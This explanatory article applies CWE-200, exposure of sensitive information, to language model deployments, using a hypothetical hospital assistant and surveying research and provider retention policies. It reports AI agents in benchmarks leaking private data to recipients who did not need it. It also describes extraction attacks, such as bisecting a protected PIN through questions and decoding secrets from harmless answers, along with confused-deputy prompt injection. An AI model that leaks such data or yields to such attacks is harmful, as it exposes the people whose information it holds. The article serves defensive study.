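# Exposure of sensitive information to unauthorised actors (CWE-200) in large language model deployments

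## What does CWE-200 cover, and what are the parts of a language model deployment?

CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor", is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the types of mistake that make software and hardware insecure. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, has 1,477 entries, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Of these, 956 are weaknesses, and the rest are groupings, views and retired entries. Security teams use CWE numbers as shared labels. A CVE record, which is a numbered public notice of one vulnerability in a product, usually includes a CWE number for the type of mistake behind it.

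A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Hospitals, banks and software firms build assistants by connecting such models to instructions, document stores, logs and other software. Together, these parts make up a deployment. CWE-200 dates from 2006 and does not mention language models, but its terms (products, actors, information) are general enough to cover a chatbot as well as a web server.

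### Weakness, vulnerability, attack and impact

People often use these four words loosely, and mixing them up causes most of the confusion about CWE-200. A login page among the code examples in MITRE's *CWE-200* shows how they differ. The program checks the username first and then the password. A visitor who types an unknown username gets a message about the username, while one who types a real username with the wrong password gets a message about the password.

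The weakness is the pair of different replies. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". It is a type of mistake that any programmer can make in any language. A vulnerability is that mistake in a particular product, where somebody can exploit it. The *CAPEC Glossary*, from MITRE's companion catalogue of attack patterns, classes a weakness as a vulnerability once there is a way to exploit it, even in theory.

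The attack is what an adversary does with the weakness. In this case, someone runs a long list of likely usernames through the form and keeps every one that produces the message about the password. The impact is that the attacker now has a list of valid usernames, which is half of what a login requires. The repair is to show the same message whether the username or the password is wrong.

Now suppose the same website has no such flaw, but an administrator left a backup of the user table in a public folder. The attacker gets the same list of usernames. The impact is identical, but the mistake and the repair are different, so a catalogue of mistakes has to list the two cases separately.

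### From pillar to variant

CWE sorts weaknesses into four levels by how specific they are. A pillar is the most abstract and describes the theme shared by all the weaknesses beneath it. A class is also very general and normally independent of any language or technology. A base weakness has enough detail for a programmer to work out how to detect and prevent it. A variant is tied to a certain type of product, typically with a specific language or technology. By MITRE's rough count, a class specifies one or two of five dimensions (behaviour, property, technology, language and resource), a base two or three, and a variant three to five.

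A flaw in some ACTi security cameras shows how CWE's levels fit together. The cameras' web application put usernames and passwords in web addresses, so the passwords could turn up in browser histories and web server logs. The CVE record for the flaw appears in GCVE's *Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor*, a vulnerability database page that reproduces the CWE 5.0 entry for CWE-200 and the records that cite it. The record is tagged both CWE-598 and CWE-200. CWE-598 is a variant that covers sensitive data in the query string of a web request. It sits under CWE-201, a base weakness that covers sensitive information in any data a program sends. CWE-201 sits under CWE-200, a class that covers exposure of information by any means. CWE-200 sits under another class, CWE-668, which sits under the pillar CWE-664, "Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime". Someone could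 fix the camera using the description of CWE-598 alone, but would learn almost nothing about the flaw from the pillar.

CWE-200's parent, MITRE's *CWE-668*, covers exposing a resource to the wrong "control sphere", and CWE-200 is the case where that resource is information. A control sphere is the set of resources and behaviours open to one actor, or to a group of actors under the same restrictions. On a server, the administrators might form one sphere and the ordinary users, each with a personal directory, another. The boundary can fail in two directions. Loose file permissions may let strangers into a user's private files, or a user who should reach only those files may reach the rest of the system because the program never checks what the user requests.

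Developers do not always write these boundaries down. MITRE accepts that a product's security policy is generally implicit, so readers have to infer it from the code or the programmer's assumptions. This makes the word "explicitly" in the definition of CWE-200 harder to apply.

### The CWE-200 entry

Under CWE-200's definition, a product has this weakness when it exposes sensitive information to an actor "not explicitly authorized to have access to that information". In version 5.0, MITRE kept the definition's wording from version 4.20. It moved the longer explanation into a new field called Technical Nuance without changing its lists, and reworded the advice on tagging.

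The entry was called "Information Leak (Information Disclosure)" until 2009 and "Information Exposure" until 2020. MITRE now avoids "leak" because programmers also use it for a memory leak, a failure to release memory. In its glossary, MITRE counts both intentional and unintentional disclosure as exposure, so even a developer who publishes information deliberately can expose it.

MITRE treats information as sensitive if only authorised actors should have access to it. The entry gives seven kinds as examples. The first is personal information, such as private messages, financial data, health records, location and contact details. Another is business secrets and intellectual property. Three more are the state of the system (such as its operating system and installed packages), the layout of the network, and the product's own code or internal state. The remaining two are easy to overlook. They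 are metadata, such as connection logs or message headers, and "indirect information", which an outsider infers by observing a difference between two internal operations. The login page is an example of indirect information, because an attacker can use it to work out a list of usernames that it never displays.

Sensitive to whom? MITRE names four parties, each with its own expectations:

- the people who use the product;
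- people and organisations whose information the product handles, including those who have never used it;
- the administrators of the product and of the systems and networks it runs on;
- the developer.

These expectations can conflict. For example, a developer may think it helpful to show a server's configuration on a web page, while the server's administrator may strongly object.

The entry then sets out three routes by which exposure happens, and they differ in where the mistake lies.

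In the first, code deliberately puts sensitive information in something that outsiders are supposed to receive, when it should have removed that information. One of MITRE's examples is a web page that prints a customer's social security and credit card numbers even though the page doesn't need them.

Information can also be exposed indirectly, through some other mistake. For example, when a script fails, the error message can include the program's full path on the server. MITRE reproduces a real database error that contains an account name and its password in plain text. The program passed on whatever the database returned, so it revealed the password without any developer intending it to.

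In the last route, information is stored where it should be, such as medical records in a database, but a different weakness gives unauthorised people access to it. MITRE calls this exposure "resultant", meaning that it follows from another weakness. The "primary" weakness is the root cause, which here is whatever let those people in, so the repair is to fix the access rather than remove the records.

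### Why MITRE discourages the tag

Given all this, it may be surprising that MITRE does not want people to use CWE-200 for real vulnerabilities. The entry carries the mark "Discouraged", and the reason is the distinction between mistake and impact. Loss of confidentiality is an impact, and more than 400 CWE entries can lead to it. (Version 4.20 had "dozens" in one paragraph and "over 400" in another; version 5.0 changed "dozens" to "many".)

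MITRE's standard contrast to CWE-200 is the out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads past the end of a block of memory and returns whatever lies next to it, which might be a password. This exposes information, but the programmer's mistake was a missing length check, and the program would have the same flaw if the neighbouring memory held only zeros. Tagging the vulnerability as CWE-200 would hide that mistake. The rule is therefore to use the number of the error that caused the disclosure, and to keep CWE-200 and its descendants for mistakes in code that "explicitly manage, store, transfer, or cleanse sensitive information". For access control faults, MITRE points to the entries on authorisation (CWE-285), authentication (CWE-287) and permissions (CWE-732). CWE-668 is also marked "Discouraged", because people use it as a catch-all too.

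Many people ignore the advice. GCVE lists 16,479 records with the CWE-200 tag, and the weakness was on MITRE's own 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous. One record from May 2026 concerns SvelteKit, a framework for building websites. With rare timing, one of its functions could merge simultaneous requests from different users and send one user's data to another. The record's only tag is CWE-200, which covers the exposure of the data but not the merging that caused it. CWE-488, "Exposure of Data Element to Wrong Session", is also a child of CWE-668 and looks like a closer fit.

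It would be unfair to blame all of this on carelessness. A record on firmware in some small Intel computers is a single sentence that begins with the title of CWE-200 almost word for word and doesn't identify the underlying mistake. Someone tagging the record from that sentence alone could hardly choose a better label. The large total probably reflects, in part, how little vendors disclose about their errors. Either way, it is a poor measure of how often programmers make any particular mistake.

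The useful labels are mostly one level down. Seven of them matter for language models:

| Entry | Name | An ordinary case |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-201 | Insertion of Sensitive Information Into Sent Data | A reply includes email addresses that users chose to hide |
| CWE-203 | Observable Discrepancy | A login page gives different replies for a wrong username and a wrong password |
| CWE-209 | Generation of Error Message Containing Sensitive Information | A database error shows the password |
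| CWE-213 | Exposure of Sensitive Information Due to Incompatible Policies | The developer meant to show something that users or administrators consider private |
| CWE-359 | Exposure of Private Personal Information to an Unauthorized Actor | A stranger sees someone's health record |
| CWE-497 | Exposure of Sensitive System Information to an Unauthorized Control Sphere | A web page displays the server's configuration |
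| CWE-532 | Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File | An app writes the user's location to its error log |

MITRE places all seven at the base level and groups them with CWE-200. Six are its direct children. CWE-532 is a grandchild in the main hierarchy, by way of CWE-538, which is about putting sensitive information into files or directories that outsiders can reach. In the simplified hierarchy that MITRE keeps for tagging published vulnerabilities, it comes directly under CWE-200. MITRE's *CWE VIEW* of deprecated entries, in version 5.0, has none of the seven on it. MITRE permits the use of CWE-201 for real vulnerabilities, and MITRE's *CWE-201* gives the reason: the base level is a preferred one for recording root causes. (CWE also has material specific to AI, which matters when it comes to choosing an entry for a given failure.)

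CWE-213 differs from the other entries in that the product works exactly as its developer intended, but the developer's policy doesn't account for someone else's. According to MITRE's *CWE-213*, the entry is a candidate for deprecation because CWE-359 already covers personal privacy and CWE-497 covers what administrators care about. People still use it, including for at least one product that contains a language model. CIRCL's *CWE 213*, a listing from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes a July 2025 record about GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have read internal notes in the responses of GitLab Duo, the platform's AI assistant. The notes were stored in one part of the system and exposed through another, so tracing such a leak requires knowing the system's parts.

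### One request through a hospital's assistant

A hypothetical hospital offers patients a support assistant on its website, built from standard parts. A software company developed the assistant, the hospital's IT staff administer it, and an outside supplier runs the language model on its own servers. The users are patients, but the assistant also handles information about people who will never use it, such as a daughter whose phone number is in a patient's file as an emergency contact. The deployment therefore involves all four of MITRE's parties: the developer, the administrators, the users, and other people whose information the assistant handles.

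Ines had a knee operation last week. She logs in and asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets. Her message goes first to the application, ordinary software that identifies her from her login. The application then starts to assemble the context window, which is all the text the model will read to produce this answer.

Every patient's request begins with the same system prompt, which patients don't see on the screen. It contains the developer's instructions to use plain language, never offer a diagnosis, and send anyone with chest pain to the emergency number. It might also include details meant only for staff, like the duty pharmacist's extension.

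Next the application looks for relevant documents, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Earlier, an indexing program split the hospital's leaflets and discharge letters into passages and computed an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The application now computes an embedding for Ines's question, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and copies them into the context window. It finds a leaflet on painkillers and a paragraph from her discharge letter. The search doesn't check who is allowed to read a passage, so another patient's letter about ibuprofen after a knee operation would match just as well. Only a separate filter that checks whose letter it is would exclude it.

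Memory works in a similar way. A typical model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so if the assistant appears to remember Ines, it is because the application saved notes after an earlier conversation and now adds them to the new request. One note records that she once mentioned a stomach ulcer. The application adds her new message last.

The model receives all this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Markers show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority. But that priority is a learned tendency, and it isn't enforced the way an operating system enforces file permissions. The model runs the same computation over text from several control spheres, in the terms of CWE-668: the developer's instructions, the hospital's documents, Ines's history and whatever she typed.

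That computation depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The model uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process. The weights are the same for every patient, and Ines's question does not change them. A model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training data, which is called memorisation, even though its weights contain no table of records that someone could look up. If the hospital had trained the model further on old conversations with patients, fragments of those conversations might be recoverable from the weights without a document store.

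To answer properly, the assistant has to find out what the new tablets are. The context window also contains descriptions of tools, which are functions that the application can run for the model. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of the prescription lookup and Ines's patient number. The tool call has no effect by itself. The application reads it, queries the prescriptions database under the application's own account, and adds the result to the context window. Then the model runs again on the longer text. The application's account can probably read every patient's prescriptions, so the application has to check that the number in the tool call is Ines's. An assistant may repeat this process several times for one question. The prescription lookup only reads data, but some tools send things out, such as emails.

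The tablets are an anti-inflammatory in the same family as ibuprofen. The model writes an answer advising Ines not to combine the two and to speak to the pharmacist, and her browser displays it. Displaying the answer is a separate step because the browser may turn parts of the text into links or fetch an image from an address in it. Ines sees only a few sentences, and the other text the model read, from the system prompt to the raw prescription record, is hidden context.

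The application also writes a log. Engineers need to know why an assistant gave a bad answer, so such logs often hold the entire context window, the tool calls and their results, as well as the final text. The supplier may keep a copy on its own servers. An engineer who opens the log can see more about Ines than she saw on her screen, including the note about her ulcer, and may work for a company she has never heard of.

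The supplier also runs the model for other customers, or tenants, on the same machines. Its servers may store the results of computations on text that comes up often, such as the hospital's system prompt, and reuse them when that text appears again. Requests that reuse stored results finish sooner. The supplier sends the answer to Ines in small encrypted pieces as the model produces it. Anyone who can watch the network connection can see the size and timing of the pieces, though an eavesdropper cannot read them.

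## When does information flowing through a model count as exposure?

Ines's question about ibuprofen sent information to the supplier, the log and anyone watching the network, as well as to Ines. Whether any of these flows is an exposure under CWE-200 depends on four questions:

- What information is it?
- Whose policy protects it?
- Which actor observes it?
- Through which channel?

Suppose the search picks up another patient's discharge letter, and the model repeats a line from it to Ines. This is an exposure in which the information is a health record, the policy is the other patient's and the hospital's, the observer is Ines, and the channel is the displayed answer. Showing the same line to the surgeon who wrote the letter would not be an exposure. The pharmacist's extension in the system prompt is a milder case, because only the hospital has an interest in hiding it, and it has no such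 interest if it already prints the number on its leaflets.

The question about policy is easy to skip because so few policies are written down. The hospital may be content to let the supplier keep copies of the log, while Ines assumes that only her care team reads what she types. Under CWE-200, both expectations count, so the hospital's consent doesn't settle whether the supplier's copies are an exposure.

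Whether a model's output counts as exposure depends on who receives it, because a model can produce sensitive text that never reaches anybody. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies private details in the tool calls of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Its test software captured each call before it ran, so the results count what the agents would have sent, and no outsider received anything. An application that blocks such a call before it runs has prevented an exposure.

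### Permission comes before the context window

A file server checks whether a user has permission to read a file and refuses if they don't, but a model has no such step. Instructing the model to "never show patients the staff notes" makes disclosure less likely but does not rule it out.

The application therefore has to decide who may see a text before adding it to the context window, while it still knows whose document it is and who is asking. In a document search, that means dropping passages the user isn't allowed to read. Once text is in the window, a cautious designer assumes that anyone who reads the answer could learn it.

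Tools bring a related problem called the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy named it in 1988 with a story about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had the right to write to files in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no right to change that file, but the system checked only the compiler's rights.

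The hospital's assistant is a confused deputy if it looks up another patient's prescriptions at Ines's request, because the database checks only the application's rights. Besides comparing the patient number with her login, the application can run the lookup with Ines's rights instead of its own. Language models can easily become confused deputies because the request may come from a document the model reads rather than from the user, which is one form of prompt injection.

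### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the classic standard for how much an observer may learn. It treats a computer as a machine that takes commands from many users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Their definition is easiest to follow as an experiment. Take any sequence of commands *w* from all the users, run it, and record what a user *u* sees at the end. Then delete every command that came from group *G*, run the rest from the same starting point, and record what *u* sees again. *G* does not interfere with *u* if, for every possible *w*,

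view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, *w* without *G*'s commands).

Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands for creating, writing, changing and deleting the file must not interfere with *u*, the system must always report to *u* that the file does not exist, whatever other people have done to it. Even "access denied" would break the rule, because it would reveal that somebody had created the file.

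The same idea applies to secrets. Changing only the secret must not change what an unauthorised observer sees. Because language models usually generate text partly at random, this means that every possible answer must be exactly as likely after the change as before it.

If a secret must have no effect on a model's output probabilities, a model with the secret in its context window will hardly ever meet the standard. Changing one digit of the pharmacist's extension in the system prompt will slightly shift the probabilities of the next token, even if the question is about parking. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) conclude that the output carries information about a secret as long as both are in the same context window. In practice, the dependable way to meet the standard is to keep the secret out of the window.

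Noninterference also rules out programs that people need. A login page has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords, and each response reveals a little about the password. For programs like this, the useful question is how much information gets out. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, uses a password checker to examine how to define that amount.

### Measuring a leak in bits

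One bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The size of a leak is the observer's uncertainty before it minus their uncertainty after it. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so if all are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

A bank's assistant might have a customer's four-digit PIN in its context window and an instruction never to print it. If a stranger asks whether the PIN is 5,000 or higher and the assistant answers truthfully, only 5,000 of the 10,000 possible PINs remain. Each further question can halve the remaining candidates, so the stranger can learn the PIN with 14 questions, since 14 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 values. A filter searching the assistant's answers for the PIN would find nothing, because the assistant never printed it.

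A cash machine that displays "wrong PIN" also leaks information about the PIN, but far less. A single guess reveals about 0.0015 bits on average, so a card that locks after three wrong guesses is reasonably safe.

Two programs can leak the same number of bits on average but carry different risks. A program that always reveals the first two digits of a four-digit PIN leaks 6.6 bits on average, and so does one that prints the entire PIN half the time and otherwise reveals nothing. A thief's best guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right against the first program and is right about half the time against the second. A figure in bits should therefore come with the chance that an attacker guesses the secret outright.

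Fairoze and colleagues put a random number in the context window of each of eight commercial models and told the model to protect it. All eight refused to reveal the number when asked directly. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of numbers of the same length. To infer the protected number from the answers, they trained a small decoder model on the target model's responses to numbers they had chosen, so that the decoder could learn how each number affected the output.

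With two-digit numbers, the initial uncertainty is 6.64 bits. The best attack reduced it to 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to 6.62 for GPT-5.4 nano. With four digits, the most successful attack adapted each request to the digits already recovered, and 82% of the time it recovered the whole number from Claude Opus 4.6.

The leak probably occurs because a model instructed to protect a number tends to avoid writing it, even in a list of random numbers, so the number can be inferred from its absence. Stronger instructions can make this worse. On Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder's accuracy per digit was 5% with a terse instruction, below the 10% expected by chance, but 64% with a long, emphatic policy.

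These are best cases for the attacker, who has to know the number's length and needs a system prompt that singles it out. Requests for open-ended writing leaked almost nothing, though that may be specific to numbers. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote short stories while holding a secret word. The word never appeared in the stories, but the larger models' choice of themes still gave information about it. Telling them to avoid anything associated with the word inverted the leak instead of removing it, presumably because conspicuous avoidance is also a clue.

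### Contextual integrity

Noninterference and bits measure whether information gets through, but not whether it should. For example, Ines's surgeon ought to learn about her stomach ulcer, and a system that withheld this would be dangerous.

In 2004, Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of technology and ethics, proposed a different standard called contextual integrity. Under it, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms about where information may go in the setting where it was shared. According to *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), a flow can depart from those norms in its actor, recipient, type of content or "transmission principle", which means the terms on which information passes, such as in confidence.

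On this view, a flow can be wrong even when the recipient has access. The engineer who opens the hospital's log has permission to read it. But Ines mentioned her ulcer to get safe advice about painkillers. If the engineer reads the note while investigating an unrelated crash, the information has left the setting in which Ines shared it. Access lists usually record who may open a file, but not for what purpose.

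The CWE entry closest to contextual integrity is CWE-213, which covers exposure due to incompatible policies. According to MITRE, such exposure can arise at several stages of development. For instance, the policy may leave out one of the parties, or the designer may choose a way of exchanging data that gives access to more than anyone needs. CWE-213 matches contextual integrity only partly, because it compares what particular parties want and applies when the product works as designed. The norms of a setting may not be written in any policy, and an assistant can break them in ways its developer never intended.

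### Testing models on context

Researchers have turned contextual integrity into tests for models. An early one, ConfAIde (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023), has four tiers of difficulty. The hardest includes writing up a meeting for people who should not learn a secret that came up in it. According to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time.

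ConfAIde's cases typically involve a single secret, while CIMemories tests an assistant that remembers many facts about one person. It has 10 invented people, each with about 147 facts covering areas such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. The model receives all of a person's facts and has to write a message, perhaps to a landlord or a loan officer. On average, the message needs about seven of these facts and should leave out 84.

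GPT-5 judged where each fact belongs from three points of view, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned about it, and only unanimous verdicts were kept. Another model then checked the messages and counted a fact as revealed only if a message stated it in full.

Across eight models, the share of facts that appeared where they didn't belong ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. In one message to a landlord about a lease, a model included the date the state suspended the tenant's nursing licence.

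The measure is deliberately strict. Each model wrote every message five times, and a fact counted against the model if it appeared even once in any task where it should not have. A fact with a 5% chance of appearing in a single message has a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five. GPT-5's figure was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it did each task five times. The measure still fairly reflects the risk to someone who uses an assistant every day, because a fact has to reach the landlord only once to be exposed.

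GPT-4o had a low figure, but it included only 44% of the facts its messages needed. GPT-5 also revealed less of everything, including what the recipient needed to know, when told to put privacy first.

Two later tests, both from 2026, used agents, which look for information themselves and then send something. In Goel and Gurevych's test, the agent works in a set of personal apps, and nobody is attacking it. If asked to send a colleague the list of office supplies, for example, it may include personal shopping from the same list. The 15 agents tested leaked information in between 13.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 98.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the 117 scenarios. Both of these models usually included what the task required.

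Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and Slack. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate. An agent running GPT-6 Astra found a sensitive background check among the documents and sent it to the hiring manager, who didn't need it. Leaks occurred in 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. Every combination of model and framework completed more than 93% of its tasks, so a high completion rate did not mean few leaks.

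The leak rate also depended on the software around the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked information in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, about 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code. The type of information made an even larger difference. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they should have protected, but 84.7% of the personal preferences. They seem to recognise information that is sensitive everywhere much better than information that is sensitive only when a certain person sees it, which is the case contextual integrity is about.

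These percentages don't measure how often models leak information in everyday use. Guo and colleagues worded their tasks to tempt agents into oversharing, and kept only those on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked information. Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios that made other agents leak, and advise reading their figures as a ranking. The percentages also don't show a trend since 2023, because CIMemories counts facts while the agent tests count tasks with at least one leak.

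A deeper objection concerns whose norms these are. In both CIMemories and AgentCIScope, a language model playing different characters decided what was appropriate, although Guo and colleagues also checked the verdicts against privacy laws and had people validate them. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models often invokes contextual integrity without following its basic principles, and that it overlooks how much a model's answers depend on the wording of the prompt. This sensitivity to wording is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but it seems unlikely to explain a background check being sent to the wrong inbox.

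A permission check would not have stopped that message, since the agent was entitled to read the file. Giving an agent less data can help. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, a design that limits the agent to the data relevant to its task. Goel and Gurevych tried three lightweight measures, which cut leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points in the runs where agents attempted the task. The agents also did the tasks better, so the trade-off that appeared with GPT-5 may not be inevitable.

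### Inferring what nobody disclosed

Suppose Ines asks a model whether she can take her tablets before dawn and after sunset for the next month. She hasn't mentioned religion, but the model can guess that she is fasting for Ramadan. Does that guess count as exposure?

There is a good case that nobody has exposed any information. Ines wrote the message herself, the assistant was supposed to read it, and an attentive pharmacist would make the same guess. No stored record has reached the wrong person, and a programmer would find no missing check to add. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave this problem, the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information, outside their approach.

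The opposing argument is that religion is sensitive, and Ines may lose as much from a correct guess as from a stolen record. A model can also easily make such guesses about millions of people, which no pharmacist could. Contextual integrity supports this view, because she gave her schedule to get medical advice, not to be profiled. CWE-200 also supports it to some extent, since MITRE includes "indirect information" among the things a product can expose.

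But the login page that reveals usernames has a stored list of them, while the hospital's assistant has no record of Ines's religion until the model makes a guess. Under CWE-200, the guess alone is probably not an exposure. But if the application saves the guess as a memory note and shows it to someone else, the deployment then holds personal information about Ines, whether or not the guess is right, and the four questions apply as usual.

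Information that a deployment already holds can also leak through inference. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to detect from Claude Opus 4.6's routine messages whether the user's saved memories included a certain fact, such as a health condition. Its rate of correct detections was 32 percentage points higher than its rate of false alarms, compared with 6 points for a model that checked only for explicit mentions. The experiment used a single invented user, but it suggests that tests like CIMemories, which count only explicit statements, miss some leaks.

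### The channels

The table below applies the questions about observer and channel to a deployment like the hospital's. The last column uses short names for CWE-200's three routes. "Insertion" means the code itself inserts the information, "another mistake" means a different mistake causes the insertion, and "open access" means the information is stored where it should be but is open to unauthorised actors. MITRE wrote these routes for ordinary code, so some matches are approximate, especially where the model determines what to include. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, separately lists places where such applications disclose information.

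| Channel | Possible unauthorised observer | Closest route in CWE-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sent to an outside supplier | The supplier's staff | Insertion, if the application sends details that the task doesn't need |
| Log of a request | Engineers, or strangers who find the log | Insertion for engineers who should see less; open access for strangers |
| Hidden context repeated in an answer | The user | Insertion, if the developer put a secret in text that the model can repeat |
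| Retrieved document | A user who may not read it | Open access, because a permission check is missing |
| Stored memory | Another user, or the recipient of a message | Open access for another user; insertion for a recipient |
| Training data that the model reproduces | Anyone who can query the model | Insertion, if the developer should have removed the data before training |
| Tool call | The person or service that receives it | Insertion if the design sends too much; another mistake if prompt injection causes it |
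| Link or image in a displayed answer | The owner of the server at that address | Another mistake |
| Patterns in harmless answers | A user who sends many requests | Another mistake |
| Timing and message size | An eavesdropper or another tenant | Another mistake, as the nearest match |

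## Does putting confidential data into a prompt expose it?

A nurse at a hospital wants a summary of Ines's discharge letter. The nurse could paste the letter into the hospital's own assistant, which reaches the model through a business account, or into a consumer chatbot through a personal account. Either way, the model provider receives the letter. Under CWE-200, this is exposure only if the provider, or someone who later gets the letter from it, isn't authorised to have it. Whether they are authorised can depend on which account the nurse uses, even if both use the same model.

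### The path of a prompt

The nurse's browser encrypts the letter before sending it, so the companies that carry the traffic can't read it, though its size and timing may still reveal something. The provider or one of its contractors then decrypts it. Other software sends requests to OpenAI's models through an interface called an API. According to the API's documentation, OpenAI uses Cloudflare's network to decrypt requests to its American and European regional addresses. Cloudflare acts as a "sub-processor", a company that handles data on the provider's behalf, and its access is authorised as long as the hospital's contract permits sub-processors.

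The model has to process the prompt as readable text. Automated safety systems may also check the text, but no person needs to see it at this step. OpenAI may also store the model's encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours on the machine that produced them, to speed up requests that repeat the same text.

Some copies last longer. A consumer chatbot saves the conversation in the user's history, where anyone who gets into the nurse's account can read it. OpenAI keeps a log of API requests to detect abuse, which may contain the prompts and answers. Some API features store more. Conversations, for example, keeps text until the customer deletes it. If the application connects the model to outside tools, those services keep what they receive under their own policies. The hospital's application also writes its own log, which the provider's promises don't cover.

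People may read some of this text. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may open consumer chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve models. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers, some of them from outside companies, read a subset of chats with its Gemini assistant. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to these companies, but a letter with Ines's name at the top can still identify her.

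The nurse's agreement with the provider authorises these reviewers, but neither Ines nor the hospital agreed to it. Both companies warn consumers not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

If the provider trains a model on the conversation, the model may memorise parts of it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, withdrawing permission later stops future training on the data, but the data stays in models Anthropic has already trained and in training runs already in progress.

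A deleted chat disappears from the user's screen at once, but OpenAI and Anthropic may take up to 30 days to remove it from their systems. Deleting a ChatGPT chat may not delete files uploaded to it, because ChatGPT can save them separately, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

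The providers also make an exception for legal duties. In a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would normally have deleted. The order didn't change whether OpenAI could train on those chats.

### Consumer and business terms

OpenAI may train its models on consumer chats unless the user opts out, Anthropic may if the user allows it, and Google may while a setting called Keep Activity is on. OpenAI doesn't train on content from business accounts by default. Google promises business users of Gemini that, without their permission, it won't train its models on their content or have people review it.

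Exposure can also depend on whether the customer pays. Under the May 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which Google has since replaced, human reviewers could read prompts that developers sent through the free service. Google did not use paid customers' prompts to improve its products.

The table compares how long the companies keep text. The figures for Anthropic's API come from its page *How long do you store my organization's data?*. All the companies may keep data longer if the law requires it.

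| Service | Usual period | Longer or separate storage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Chats that OpenAI has already separated from the account, or needs for security |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Some features store text until the customer deletes it |
| Claude, personal account | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training; up to 2 years if safety systems flag the chat |
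| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if safety systems flag the text |
| Gemini, personal account | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read |
| Gemini app, business account | 18 months by default; administrators can choose 3 or 36 months, or turn history off, which leaves 72 hours | Feedback for up to 18 months |

A business account therefore doesn't always mean shorter storage. Its main advantages for the hospital are administrator control over the settings and tighter limits on training and human review.

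Organisations with stricter duties can ask for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. At OpenAI, this needs approval. Even when it is on, some API features still store data, and OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them.

In 2026, zero retention became less certain for the most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has required 30 days of retention for its Mythos-class models since 9 June, even from organisations that previously had zero retention. It does this because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored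 text. A few approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

OpenAI has tried to look for the same patterns without giving its staff access to the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that examine related requests together while the text stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. But in its API documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, with advance notice. In one version of this arrangement, staff may read text that automated systems have flagged. A hospital with a zero-retention agreement should therefore check the terms again whenever it changes models or starts using a new feature.

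### Misuse, agreed handling and product failure

In 2023, Samsung employees gave ChatGPT confidential material on several occasions. According to SC Media's *Leaky chatbots*, which misdates the case to 2022, they uploaded source code from a semiconductor plant while troubleshooting a bug. They also used the chatbot to optimise a test sequence for chips and to transcribe a confidential meeting.

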